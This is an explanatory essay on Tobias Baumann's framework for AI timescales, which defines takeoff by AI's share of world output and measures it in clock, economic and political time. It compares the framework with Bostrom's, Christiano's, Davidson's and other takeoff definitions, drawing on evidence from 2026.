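# Tobias Baumann's framework for AI timescales: arrival, takeoff speed and the pace of transformation

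## What problem was Baumann's essay meant to solve?

Researchers who think about the long-run effects of artificial intelligence disagree about how soon powerful AI will come and how quickly the world will change once it does. Some of this disagreement is about words. Two people can both predict a "fast" transition while having in mind different starting points, end points and units of time. Tobias Baumann, a researcher whose main concern is preventing future suffering, tried to clarify the terms in *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, a short essay that his website, s-risks.org, dates to 28 March 2018. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to reduce suffering, also published it on its blog. In a disclaimer, Baumann wrote that most of the essay's ideas had probably appeared elsewhere and that his contribution was to collect them.

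### The vocabulary

People had long called AI takeoffs "soft" or "hard", and Baumann set out to say more precisely what those terms meant. A takeoff is the transition to a world that contains artificial general intelligence (AGI) or some comparably powerful AI, and an AI timeline is how long it will be until such AI exists. AGI, which many writers call human-level AI, can perform any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at any intellectual task.

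The stakes come from the possibility of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to take control of the world. What counts as such a lead depends on the period. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today. On a common view, whoever first has superintelligence gets such a lead, and a very quick takeoff would leave everyone else no time to catch up. Baumann added in a footnote that an actor could gain a decisive advantage without superintelligence.

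An s-risk is a risk of vastly more suffering than has occurred on Earth so far. If the arrival of powerful AI determines who holds power and what they value, it may also determine whether such suffering occurs, so people who prioritize preventing it have a reason to care how the transition goes. The essay defines terms and makes no argument about suffering. Baumann drew strategic conclusions in other posts.

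### Takeoff as the climb from human level

The best-known statement of the definition Baumann opposed is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom plotted the ability of the most advanced machine over time and marked a "human baseline", which is what a representative adult can do with the information sources and technical aids of a developed country. The takeoff starts when the curve reaches this baseline. The curve then passes the combined intellectual ability of all humanity, and the takeoff ends at "strong superintelligence", which is far higher still. Bostrom separated the question of how long it will take to reach the human baseline from the question of how fast ability will grow afterwards, so a person can expect a long wait followed by a sudden rise.

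Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which leaves time for treaties, new institutions and trial and error. A moderate one lasts months or years. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, so humanity's fate depends on the preparations people made beforehand. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff the least likely. Others disagreed, most famously in the "Foom debate" between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 instalment of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes the debate as a long argument over the plausibility of fast takeoff, among other things.

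All of this needs a curve with one vertical axis. Bostrom wrote the speed of the climb as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom called the equation merely qualitative until someone specifies how to quantify intelligence, and he warned that the curve was schematic. Still, the takeoff starts at a point on that curve, and if intelligence can't be reduced to one number, it is unclear where that point lies.

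### Why "human-level" comes too late

Baumann's objection starts from the observation that different tasks are easy for machines and for people. In 2018 programs were already superhuman at chess and Go but tended to lack common sense, and Baumann expected this unevenness to last, across both subjects and types of reasoning. He also expected machines to differ from biological minds in speed, communication bandwidth, reliability, the number of copies that can be made, and how closely they are tied to existing systems.

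Taken literally, the definition of AGI requires a system to be at least as good as humans at *every* intellectual task, so a system qualifies only once its weakest ability reaches human level. If its abilities are very uneven, the others will have passed that level earlier, many of them long before, and kept improving. By the time it qualifies, the system will therefore be far beyond humans in most domains. Baumann concluded that "human-level AI" marks the end of the transition to powerful AI, whereas Bostrom's scheme places it at the beginning.

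A small calculation, which is not in the essay, makes the logic easier to check. Score a machine on each task by its ability divided by a human's, so that 1 means parity. Let M be the score on a middling task and W the score on its weakest, and let both grow at the same rate g. Then:

- when the weakest score reaches 1, the middling score equals M/W;
- the weakest score reaches 1 later than the middling one by ln(M/W)/g.

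Suppose a machine's middling ability scores 1 today, which is human level, its weakest scores 0.01, and both grow tenfold every two years. The weakest reaches human level in four years, by which time the machine is a hundred times better than a human at the middling task. If both scores grow twice as fast, this takes two years, but the surplus is still a hundredfold. The surplus shrinks only if the weak ability grows faster than the strong ones.

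Baumann acknowledged that his conclusion holds only if we have no reason to expect human and artificial intelligence to converge much more than they have so far. The clearest way this premise could fail is whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a particular brain. An emulation would start with a human's strengths and weaknesses, so in its case "human-level" would be a good description of a moment in time. Even so, an emulation on fast hardware would think faster than its original, and its owners could copy it at will.

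Bostrom's book lists these differences, noting for instance that neurons fire at no more than about 200 hertz, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion hertz. He used them to show how far machines could eventually surpass us. Baumann used much the same facts to argue that a machine that matched us at everything would already be most of the way there. His disclaimer about old ideas was fair, since some participants in *Superintelligence 6* had come close to this argument in 2014. One asked why a human-level system able to read at great speed would not have read most of the internet while it was still below human level. Another observed that if quality of thought was the last of a machine's abilities to reach human level, the machine would be superintelligent as soon as it did.

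In a footnote, Baumann drew a second argument from the same observation and credited it to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Engineers who build AI systems may have to trade many qualities off against one another. If so, progress should be continuous, because no improvement along a single dimension would produce a vast and sudden gain. Baumann thought this counted against an "intelligence explosion", a discontinuous jump at some particular point.

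The footnote makes a separate claim, and it is weaker support than the main argument. Uneven abilities make it hard to say when a system reaches human level, but they do not by themselves make progress smooth. A system could be uneven for years and then improve suddenly once engineers fixed the one weakness that had been limiting its other abilities. Whether that happens depends on how much the abilities rely on each other, which the essay does not discuss.

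### The premise in late 2026

Eight years later, there is better evidence than chess and Go of how uneven AI abilities are. Mathematics is at the strong end. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AIs, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. In mid-2025, the headline news was still that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. In November, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. djbinder calls frontier AI systems superhuman at solving such problems, which seems accurate.

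AI's progress in mathematics is also uneven. On one day in October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed its model about 4,000 problems, and that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The model therefore made headway on about one problem in eleven. Since these were open problems, human mathematicians had not solved the other ten either, so the figure gives some indication of which problems AI can make progress on but does not show where AI falls short of people.

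Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model gets five practice episodes, keeps only the notes and code it has written, and is then scored on ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, and the runner-up, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, succeeded in 43.

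The results on individual tasks are more informative than the totals. Astra was perfect at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrives by conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. Yet in 90 attempts across the models, only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry to stay in the washing machine. Most adults can do both chores easily, though hardly any could settle a famous conjecture.

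So the premise held in late 2026, at least in the sense that machines and people had different strengths. Beyond that, the comparison supports less than it first seems to. First, the conditions are unequal, because a person loads a dishwasher with their own hands while the models steer an unfamiliar body through code. In an undated account of its own robot experiments, Anthropic found that results depend heavily on how the model is connected to the robot: models mostly fail when they must drive the joints themselves, and complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that someone has already trained. Second, the definition of AGI covers only *intellectual* tasks. If putting a plate in a rack is not one, as someone could argue, then the robot's failures do nothing to delay AGI, though they would still matter for Baumann's own notion of powerful AI, which concerns economically vital work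 of every kind. Third, two extremes cannot establish that AI will be ahead in *most* domains when it catches up in the last, which would take a survey of the domains in between.

AI weaknesses can also disappear quickly. When OpenAI released the first version of Astra in September 2026, its spatial reasoning made people wonder whether it could operate a robot. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked for a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. The results were startlingly good after five iterations. The same month, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, gave Astra a spatial memory and a library of ready-made skills such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers. Guided by the model, a humanoid robot tidied a kitchen it had never been in and fetched medicine that was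 out of view. Robots that learn from human demonstrations have also surprised experts. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of deliberately hard tasks says he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers, and no sense of force.

The dishwasher may well not remain a weakness for long, then, but closing that gap quickly would not refute Baumann. By the calculation above, speed alone shortens the wait without changing the surplus. The strong abilities have also improved quickly. djbinder recalls that a few years ago people were mocking frontier models because they could not reliably multiply. If language models learn to do laundry next year, they will already outclass mathematicians. Quick progress would, however, make Baumann's point less important in practice. If the last weaknesses all disappear within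 a few months, it will matter much less whether "human-level" refers to the start of the transition or its end, since the two would be close together in time.

A better defence of Bostrom is that his takeoff begins at *approximate* parity in *general* ability, which need not mean parity at every task. Strengths could make up for weaknesses, as they do when we call two very different people equally clever. This answers Baumann's objection to the human-level threshold as he put it, but somebody must then decide how much each ability counts. AI passed the threshold some time ago if theorem-proving gets a large weight, but is still below it if manual work does.

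Baumann proposed measuring the transition by the share of the world economy that autonomous AI systems contribute, and its length in economic and political time as well as clock time. By that measure, even a spectacular ability may count for very little at first. When asked about OpenAI's 372 results, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) answered in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of them, though he had no doubt that some would follow once people understood the ideas.

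## How does the framework measure arrival, speed and the amount of change?

Baumann defines the arrival of powerful AI as the point when autonomous AI systems contribute 50% of the world economy, and the length of the takeoff as the time their share takes to rise from 10% to 90%. The exact percentages are only suggestions. In *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, he also suggests the 50% mark as a possible definition of AGI, though he admits that this would be an unusual use of the term.

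The measure makes sense whatever form AI takes, which Baumann saw as a key advantage. One giant system in a single laboratory could produce half of the world's output, and so could millions of modest systems spread across ordinary firms. He also considered measuring the share of resources that AI controls, but thought it similar enough to the share of output that one number could represent both. However, the two shares can differ widely. A company's AI systems could do nearly all of its work while its human shareholders kept every asset and every vote. That difference matters to anyone worried about who ends up in charge.

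### Is the transition speeding up?

Baumann tests for acceleration by asking how much less time AI takes to go from 50% to 90% than from 10% to 50%. To interpret the result, we need to know how long each step would take without acceleration. The essay omits this baseline, but it is easy to calculate.

New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, and the simplest such curve is the logistic:

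s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here s is AI's share of the economy, t₀ is the date at which the share is 50%, and k sets how steep the curve is. On this curve, the ratio of AI output to all other output, s/(1 − s), grows at the constant rate k. The ratio is 1/9 when AI's share is 10%, 1 when it is 50%, and 9 when it is 90%. It therefore grows ninefold as the share rises from 10% to 50%, and ninefold again from 50% to 90%, so each half of the takeoff lasts ln(9)/k years, or about 2.2/k. With k = 0.5, each half takes 4.4 years and the whole takeoff just under nine.

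The logistic curve follows from a simple assumption, that AI output and all other output each grow at a constant percentage rate. In the example, AI output grows about 65% a year relative to the rest, and its share rises from a tenth to nine tenths within a decade, even though neither growth rate changes. So a takeoff can look dramatic without any acceleration in AI's relative growth. If the second half of the takeoff is shorter than the first, relative growth has sped up; if it is longer, relative growth has slowed, perhaps because the tasks still left to humans are the hardest to automate.

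### What counts as AI's contribution?

Baumann wanted to count only AI that makes autonomous decisions in some relevant sense, not ordinary automation or software. This exclusion makes a large difference. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the country's official output statistics, put the digital economy at 10.0% of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2022, according to *Measuring AI’s direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026). If all of that counted, the United States would have entered the takeoff by 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

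People can disagree about what counts as "autonomous", though. A commenter on the essay expected some people to say that even self-driving cars aren't autonomous AI systems, and linked to the "AI effect", the habit of no longer calling something AI once machines can do it. If the definition keeps changing in this way, AI's share could stay low forever.

AI's share of output can be high even if AI hasn't displaced anyone. Baumann noted that AI might mostly perform new tasks, which humans can't do at all or can't do profitably. For example, if human workers all keep their jobs and still produce 100 units of output, while AI adds 900 units of things nobody made before, AI's share is 90%.

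In the opposite case, AI could do a great deal of work, but people do not deploy it. For this case, Baumann suggested asking what fraction of economic activity AI could take over if people did deploy it. That fraction could be far larger than AI's actual share.

The same commenter's more basic worry was that AI might replace 90% of the human activity in today's economy, such as driving, much factory work and grocery checkouts, without anything resembling general intelligence. AI could then be transformative without posing an existential risk, and a takeoff by Baumann's measure could start and finish without the event that most people have in mind.

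Baumann can accept most of this. His notion of powerful AI does not require generality, so the comment mainly undermines the optional use of 50% as a definition of AGI. The comment also refers to "today's economy", which automation would change. When machines take over a task, it usually gets cheaper, and people spend the savings on something else. Farming once employed most people and is now a very small part of output in rich countries. Automating 90% of today's tasks may therefore leave AI with far less than 90% of tomorrow's economy. To reach 90%, AI would probably have to take over much of the new work as well, which would require more generality than the commenter's examples suggest.

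### AI's share in 2026

Baumann acknowledged that AI's contribution to complex systems may be hard to disentangle, but thought humans could still judge it reasonably well by intuition. Statisticians have found this harder. Highfill and colleagues explain that the tables behind US GDP are detailed enough to list three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking, but have no product category solely for AI. Chips, software and research for AI are counted in broader categories, and changing the government's surveys to separate them would take many years.

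The best available estimate of AI's share of the economy covers only the United States. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) imagine all AI activity moved to an island that buys electricity and labor from the human economy and sells AI services back to it. The island's GDP, which they call "AI GDP", was about $250 billion in 2025. Total US GDP was roughly $30 trillion, so AI's share was about 0.8%, below the 10% at which takeoff begins in Baumann's framework.

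Much of this figure rests on assumptions. Korinek and McKelvey started from the electricity that AI data centers use and worked out what it would cost to rent the chips, which came to $219 billion. Companies reveal little about how they divide their computing, so the estimate assumes that half goes to training and research and half to inference, which means running finished models for users. Korinek and McKelvey valued the training half at cost, as an investment, and the inference half at one and a half times cost. They then subtracted electricity, data center labor and the labor behind AI services. In billions of dollars:

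109.6 + 164.4 − 11.9 − 0.4 − 11.0 = 250.7

So the estimate is essentially the rental cost of the chips plus a markup. It does not measure what the AI systems produced or whether they acted autonomously. It includes chatbots that people use as tools, and the training of models that had yet to do any work for customers. But if a law firm uses a cheap AI model for a job and bills the client at the usual rate, nearly all of the value appears as the law firm's output.

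The dollar figure grew by about 145% in both 2024 and 2025. If that continued while the rest of the US economy grew by 5% a year, AI would reach 10% in about 2028, and the takeoff would last a little over five years. This projection is a poor forecast because it relies on only two years of growth, estimated in this way.

Falling prices make AI's share of the economy harder to interpret. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of inference of a given quality falls by about 94% a year. Adjusted for quality, AI GDP grew by more than 2,600% in 2025. Valued at 2023 prices, it comes to $31 trillion, more than the whole US economy. Korinek and McKelvey don't treat this figure as AI's share, and it would be misleading to, since customers would never have bought so much AI at 2023 prices. Baumann's measure only makes sense at current prices, and at those prices AI's share rises much less each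 year than its capabilities do. Semiconductors similarly kept a modest and fairly stable share of GDP through decades of enormous improvement.

This might change once AI competes mainly with human workers rather than with older AI. Korinek and McKelvey think AI prices could then fall more slowly or even rise, and growth in AI's capacity could show up abruptly in the statistics. In that case, a short second half of the takeoff would partly reflect prices rather than faster progress in what AI can do.

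Spending on data centers is much more visible than any of this, but Baumann's measure doesn't count it, because building them is work people do for AI and the measure covers only work done by AI. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, the economist Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that the buildout alone had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the United States imports most of what goes into it. Including the accompanying stock market boom raises the estimate to about 0.6%. Both figures are effects on demand. Furman sees debatable signs "if you squint" that AI is making the economy more productive. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also judge the effect on overall productivity to be small so far, and report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

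The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced in October 2025, comes closest to testing how much work AI could take over if firms used it wherever they could. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects from many sectors at least as well as a human professional. At the time, the best agent scored 2.5%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, though some of the gain may come from the newer models' better supporting software. The July figure is probably out of date, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in coding, reasoning and vision.

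Suppose, for illustration, that remote work makes up a third of the economy and that the index is representative of it. On the July figure, AI could then take over about 5% of economic activity. A score of 30% on the index would raise this to 10%, and the takeoff would have begun on the "if deployed" version of Baumann's measure. It is doubtful, however, that the index is representative of remote work, because a freelance project comes with a brief and a finished product, unlike much of an ordinary job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. The index is therefore better evidence of how quickly AI is improving than of how much of the economy it could take over. Still, 5% is several times AI's estimated share of US output in 2025, and slow deployment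 and low prices may explain much of the gap.

### Physical, economic and political time

Baumann also asked what units we should use to measure the length of a takeoff, and doubted that the default, physical (clock) time, was the most useful choice. If brain emulations or biological enhancement made the world move 20 times faster, the transition would involve just as much change but take much less physical time.

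Economic time adjusts for this by counting doublings of the world economy. The economy currently doubles about every 20 years, which corresponds to growth of about 3.5% a year, so each doubling counts as 20 years:

economic years = 20 × log₂(final output / initial output)

For example, five calendar years at 30% growth multiply output by 1.3⁵, or about 3.7. That is 1.9 doublings, or about 38 economic years. The same five calendar years look very different at other growth rates:

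| Annual growth | Output multiplies by | Economic years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 1.2 | 5 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 14 |
| 30% | 3.7 | 38 |
| 100% | 32 | 100 |

A takeoff can therefore be both fast and slow. Baumann found it plausible that it would be quite fast in physical time but much slower in economic or political time. He acknowledged that the formula requires growth. If output falls by 10%, economic time runs backwards by three years, which is absurd. He was willing to ignore brief dips, but the concept does not work during a long stagnation or decline.

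Political time is meant to measure how much the relative power of individuals, institutions and values changes. A transition that takes ten political years brings ten times as much change as an average year does now. There is no accepted way to quantify such change, so political time is only a concept for now.

Baumann pointed out in a footnote that the time ordinary politics would take to produce ten political years of change, or ten times the change of an average year, depends on how political change works. If it follows a steady trend, each year's change adds to the last, so this takes ten years. If it is a random walk, each year's change goes in a random direction, and much of the movement cancels out. For example, a party that gains power one year may well lose it the next. After T years, the typical distance from the starting point is only √T times one year's change, so it takes 100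 years to get ten times as far as in one year.

A random walk also makes political time hard to add up, unlike calendar or economic time. Two successive stretches of ten political years would typically leave the world about 14 political years from where it started, not 20, because √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.

We wouldn't need political time if economic growth reliably indicated how much political change was happening. Baumann thought it possible but not obvious that it does, since politics might lag behind a sudden economic acceleration, and an economic collapse might cause a lot of political change. The commenter found it implausible because the Western world had been unusually stable for 50 years despite high growth. That is a fair point about domestic politics in a few rich countries, but China's growth over the same period did much to shift power between countries, which also counts as political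 change under Baumann's definition.

The case for measuring change in wall-clock time is stronger than Baumann allowed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes a thought experiment in which the technological and political developments of 1925 to 2025 all happen within ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to Khrushchev. If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course, only faster. But human thought and learning would not speed up with technology, and many institutions keep to rigid schedules. For the people involved, it would be like living through the century at its normal pace but being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

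How much this matters depends on what causes the acceleration. In Baumann's own examples, brain emulation and biological enhancement, at least some decision-makers could think faster too. If AI causes the acceleration and humans stay as they are, calendar time still limits how much people can deliberate during the transition. At most two American presidential elections would take place during the 38 economic years in the example above.

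### The steady state

The arrival of powerful AI is one endpoint for an AI timeline. Baumann proposed another, which he called the end of history, when the relative power of different agents and value systems reaches a steady state. He did not assume that this would ever happen. The steady state could be a singleton (a single agent that rules the world according to its values), extinction, or a world of many powers in which the distribution of power and values lasts. Baumann thought an endless cycle was also conceivable but less plausible, and ignored it for simplicity.

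People who expect powerful AI to give one actor a decisive strategic advantage can treat the two endpoints as the same, because the steady state would follow almost at once. Baumann thought it quite possible that centuries or more would separate them, especially in economic or political time. He gave no argument for this, but his definitions make it less surprising. AI's share of output doesn't measure who owns the AI, so it could pass 50% while dozens of governments and companies each ran their own systems, and their relative positions could keep shifting for a long time. Centuries of economic time can also pass in much less calendar time. Two hundred economic years are ten doublings, which take about 26 calendar years at 30% annual growth.

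If power drifts at random, as in a random walk, the drift ends only when it reaches a state that the world cannot leave. Extinction is such a state, and a singleton might be one if it could suppress every challenger. A lasting balance among many powers is harder to explain, because something would have to hold it in place, such as a treaty that AI systems enforce or defenses so strong that nobody gains by attacking. Without such a mechanism, we should expect power to keep shifting.

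It would also be hard to know that a steady state had arrived, because a permanent balance of power would look much like a temporary one for its first few decades. By contrast, statisticians could in principle record the year in which AI's share passed 50%.

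## How does it compare with other accounts of takeoff speed?

Two years after Baumann's essay appeared, Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) collected the definitions then in use. Barnett had found that people who argued for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff often meant something quite different by those terms from what he had assumed.

Barnett's list, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, has a heading for "Baumann's soft takeoff", under which he describes AI's share of the economy and the three kinds of time. This is the clearest evidence that Baumann's essay influenced anyone. The heading is slightly misleading, though, because Baumann never said how long a takeoff must last to count as soft. Barnett also left out the steady state. A commenter on the list took up physical, economic and political time and added a fourth kind, "AI time", for how fast the front-runners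 develop compared with everyone else. In a footnote to *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, Baumann credited a LessWrong comment with inspiring the idea of economic time.

Some definitions on Barnett's list are not mainly about speed. In the Foom debate, Yudkowsky expected a single system to outgrow the rest of the world's ability to control it. Hanson denied that any one project would get so far ahead, but thought machine intelligence could make the economy double within months. Baumann's measure does not distinguish between one system and many, so it cannot settle this dispute.

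### Growth in world output

The best-known economic definition of takeoff speed came a month before Baumann's. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. He expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself. He argued that somebody will therefore build slightly worse AI first, and that it will already bring almost as much growth and military power as the better version.

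Even a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense would be fast, since output that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, several times faster than today. On Baumann's scale, which counts each doubling as 20 years, economic time would run five times as fast as the calendar during the four-year doubling and 20 times as fast during the one-year doubling. The LessWrong post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that Christiano's "slow" means smooth. A smooth takeoff may even finish sooner, because AI contributes to AI development throughout instead of only near the end.

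A simple model connects Christiano's test to AI's share of output, which is not part of the test itself. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labor, so world output is AI output plus human output. Suppose human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Over the four years before that, AI output rose from 1/81 to 1, and the total from about 1.01 to 2. That is just short of a doubling, and a little growth in human output would complete it. Tripling every year is therefore roughly the boundary between slow and fast takeoff.

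In Baumann's terms, this boundary is a takeoff of about four calendar years. If AI output triples each year while human output stays constant, the ratio of AI to human output grows ninefold in two years, so AI's share takes two years to go from 10% to 50% and another two to reach 90%. Any shorter takeoff is fast by Christiano's measure. If AI output only doubles each year, Baumann's takeoff lasts 6.3 years, and world output never quite doubles within a year because human output isn't growing. Longer takeoffs also never produce a one-year doubling, a case Barnett calls "no takeoff". In this model, Christiano's "slow" covers only takeoffs of roughly four to six years.

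The same model raises a problem for economic time. If human output holds steady at 1, total output is 1/0.9, or 1.11, when AI's share is 10%, and 1/0.1, or 10, when it is 90%. Output therefore grows ninefold during the takeoff, however fast AI grows. That is 3.17 doublings, or 63 economic years, whether the takeoff lasts two calendar years or 40. So any quick takeoff in this model is slow in economic time, as Baumann expected, simply because of where the 10% and 90% marks lie.

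The two measures can disagree completely, however, if human output does not hold steady. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI capabilities are exploding but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Suppose output grows by 4.5% a year for a decade, from 100 to 155, while AI's share rises from 10% to 90%. Human-produced output would fall from 90 to about 16. Most people would surely call this an enormous change, and by Baumann's measure it is a complete takeoff in ten years, but by Christiano's test it is not a takeoff of either kind.

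Moll and Imas do not predict this collapse in human output. The example only shows that growth measures how much AI adds, while AI's share also depends on how much human output it displaces.

### What AI could do

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), researched for the funder Open Philanthropy, defines takeoff by what AI can do. It measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them.

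The length of this takeoff is a distance divided by a speed. The distance is a gap in effective compute, which is the computation used to train a system, adjusted for how efficient the algorithms are. Davidson's central guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much as AI able to do 20% of them. Developers cross the gap by buying more chips, using better chips and improving algorithms, and they speed up as AI takes over part of that work:

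years of takeoff = log₁₀(gap) / (powers of ten gained per year)

Davidson's median takeoff of about three years implies that effective compute would grow about 22-fold a year to close a 10,000-fold gap. At the same pace, a hundredfold gap would close in a year and a half. Nobody had measured the gap, so the estimate rested on a guess about its size. The median is also a forecast from 2023, before much of the progress that has since changed people's expectations.

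Davidson expected significantly superhuman AI within a year of the end of the takeoff. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still very steep.

Like Baumann and unlike Bostrom, Davidson put human-level AI at the end of the takeoff. In the summary on Open Philanthropy's website, Davidson explained that the larger disagreement was about the time between AI that is below human level but hugely impactful and AI that matches humans. This resembles Baumann's view, though Baumann had reached it from the unevenness of AI abilities. Davidson thanked Lukas Gloor in the acknowledgments of the *Takeoff speeds report*, and Gloor had also commented on Baumann's draft, but this is weak evidence of influence.

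Davidson's measure corresponds to the "if deployed" version of Baumann's, except that it covers only cognitive work. If such work made up half of the economy, Davidson's takeoff would run from 10% to 50% on Baumann's scale, which is the first half of Baumann's takeoff, and the second half would need robots. Davidson distinguished this capability takeoff from an impact takeoff, which concerns AI's effect on the world. He thought the impact takeoff probably mattered more but was harder to forecast.

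Newer forecasts focus on a narrower set of abilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures takeoff from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. The milestones in AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* include a superhuman coder, then a superhuman AI researcher, meaning a system that does the best human researcher's job faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. The group expects automated research to speed up further research, so progress in AI research would drive progress in other fields.

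In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI was improving at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario. At that pace, the takeoff would have come between late 2027 and mid-2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought the superhuman researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main reason was a report by the evaluation group METR, from which they inferred that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Under their most aggressive model, the chance of this had been less than 4%.

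Davidson's estimates have also shortened. According to Lifland and colleagues, a simple model of his now predicts superintelligence in about a year if AI can keep improving its own software without needing many more chips.

These forecasts have changed a lot within one year and could change again. If they are roughly right, takeoff by this definition could end before takeoff by Baumann's definition begins, since AI's share of US output may not reach 10% until about 2028.

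### From ability to use

Ajeya Cotra thinks this difference explains much of the current disagreement about AI risk. In her Planned Obsolescence post *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she observes that even people who doubt the danger now often expect AGI within ten years, or five, or think it already exists. She suspects that many of them expect it to transform the world very slowly. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since people with the shortest timelines often mean a milder kind of AGI, which makes the wait between AGI and superintelligence look longer.

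Cotra measures takeoff speed by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would make in each calendar year if AI could do all their scientists' intellectual work in 2028. On a fast view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes, and then produces centuries' worth of inventions within months or even days. On a slow view, AI's self-improvement takes off only once machines also do the physical work behind AI, such as making chips, so visible changes come earlier and the whole process takes years. Many skeptics expect AI to speed up research only modestly, or merely to prevent stagnation.

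This is the same device as Baumann's economic time, applied to inventions instead of output. Barnett notes that Katja Grace also used it when she measured the size of a technological jump by how many years of past progress it equaled. Cotra does not mention Baumann, so she may not have taken the idea from him. Her version makes clear why the conversion rate matters. If a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, the leading country can probably impose its will on everyone else.

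The fast view depends on AI turning intelligence into physical objects very quickly. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) questions that assumption and recommends thinking harder about what it takes to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture a star's energy. If building things remains slow, AI could far outthink us for years while its share of the economy stayed small.

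Scott Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, gives numbers for several of these intervals. AGI in his sense is AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and his median date for it is 2034. He then estimates how long various things will take after that:

| Interval after AGI | 25% chance it is under | 50% chance it is under |
|---|---|---|
| AI actually does half of knowledge work ("diffusion gap") | 3 years | 10 years |
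| AI is obviously smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years |
| AI with its own labs and factories could make a century of technological progress in a year | 2 years | 10 years |

Alexander's diffusion gap lies between the two versions of Baumann's measure. It starts when AI *could* do a certain share of the work and ends when it does a somewhat smaller share. He bases his ten-year median on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in them. AI has so far spread faster. It might also manage its own adoption, for instance by doing the work of an IT department that a company would otherwise have to hire, but regulation could delay adoption for much longer.

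Alexander's median time to genius-level AI is shorter than his median time for diffusion, so he expects superhuman AI to exist in most cases before ordinary AGI has finished spreading. If so, AI's share of output would lag several years behind what AI could do. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* does not mention Baumann either.

The accounts compare as follows:

| Account | Start | End | Unit | Tracks |
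|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Clock time | Capability |
| Christiano | No fixed start | First one-year doubling of world output | Calendar years | Total output |
| Baumann | AI produces 10% of output | AI produces 90% | Clock, economic or political time | AI's share of output |
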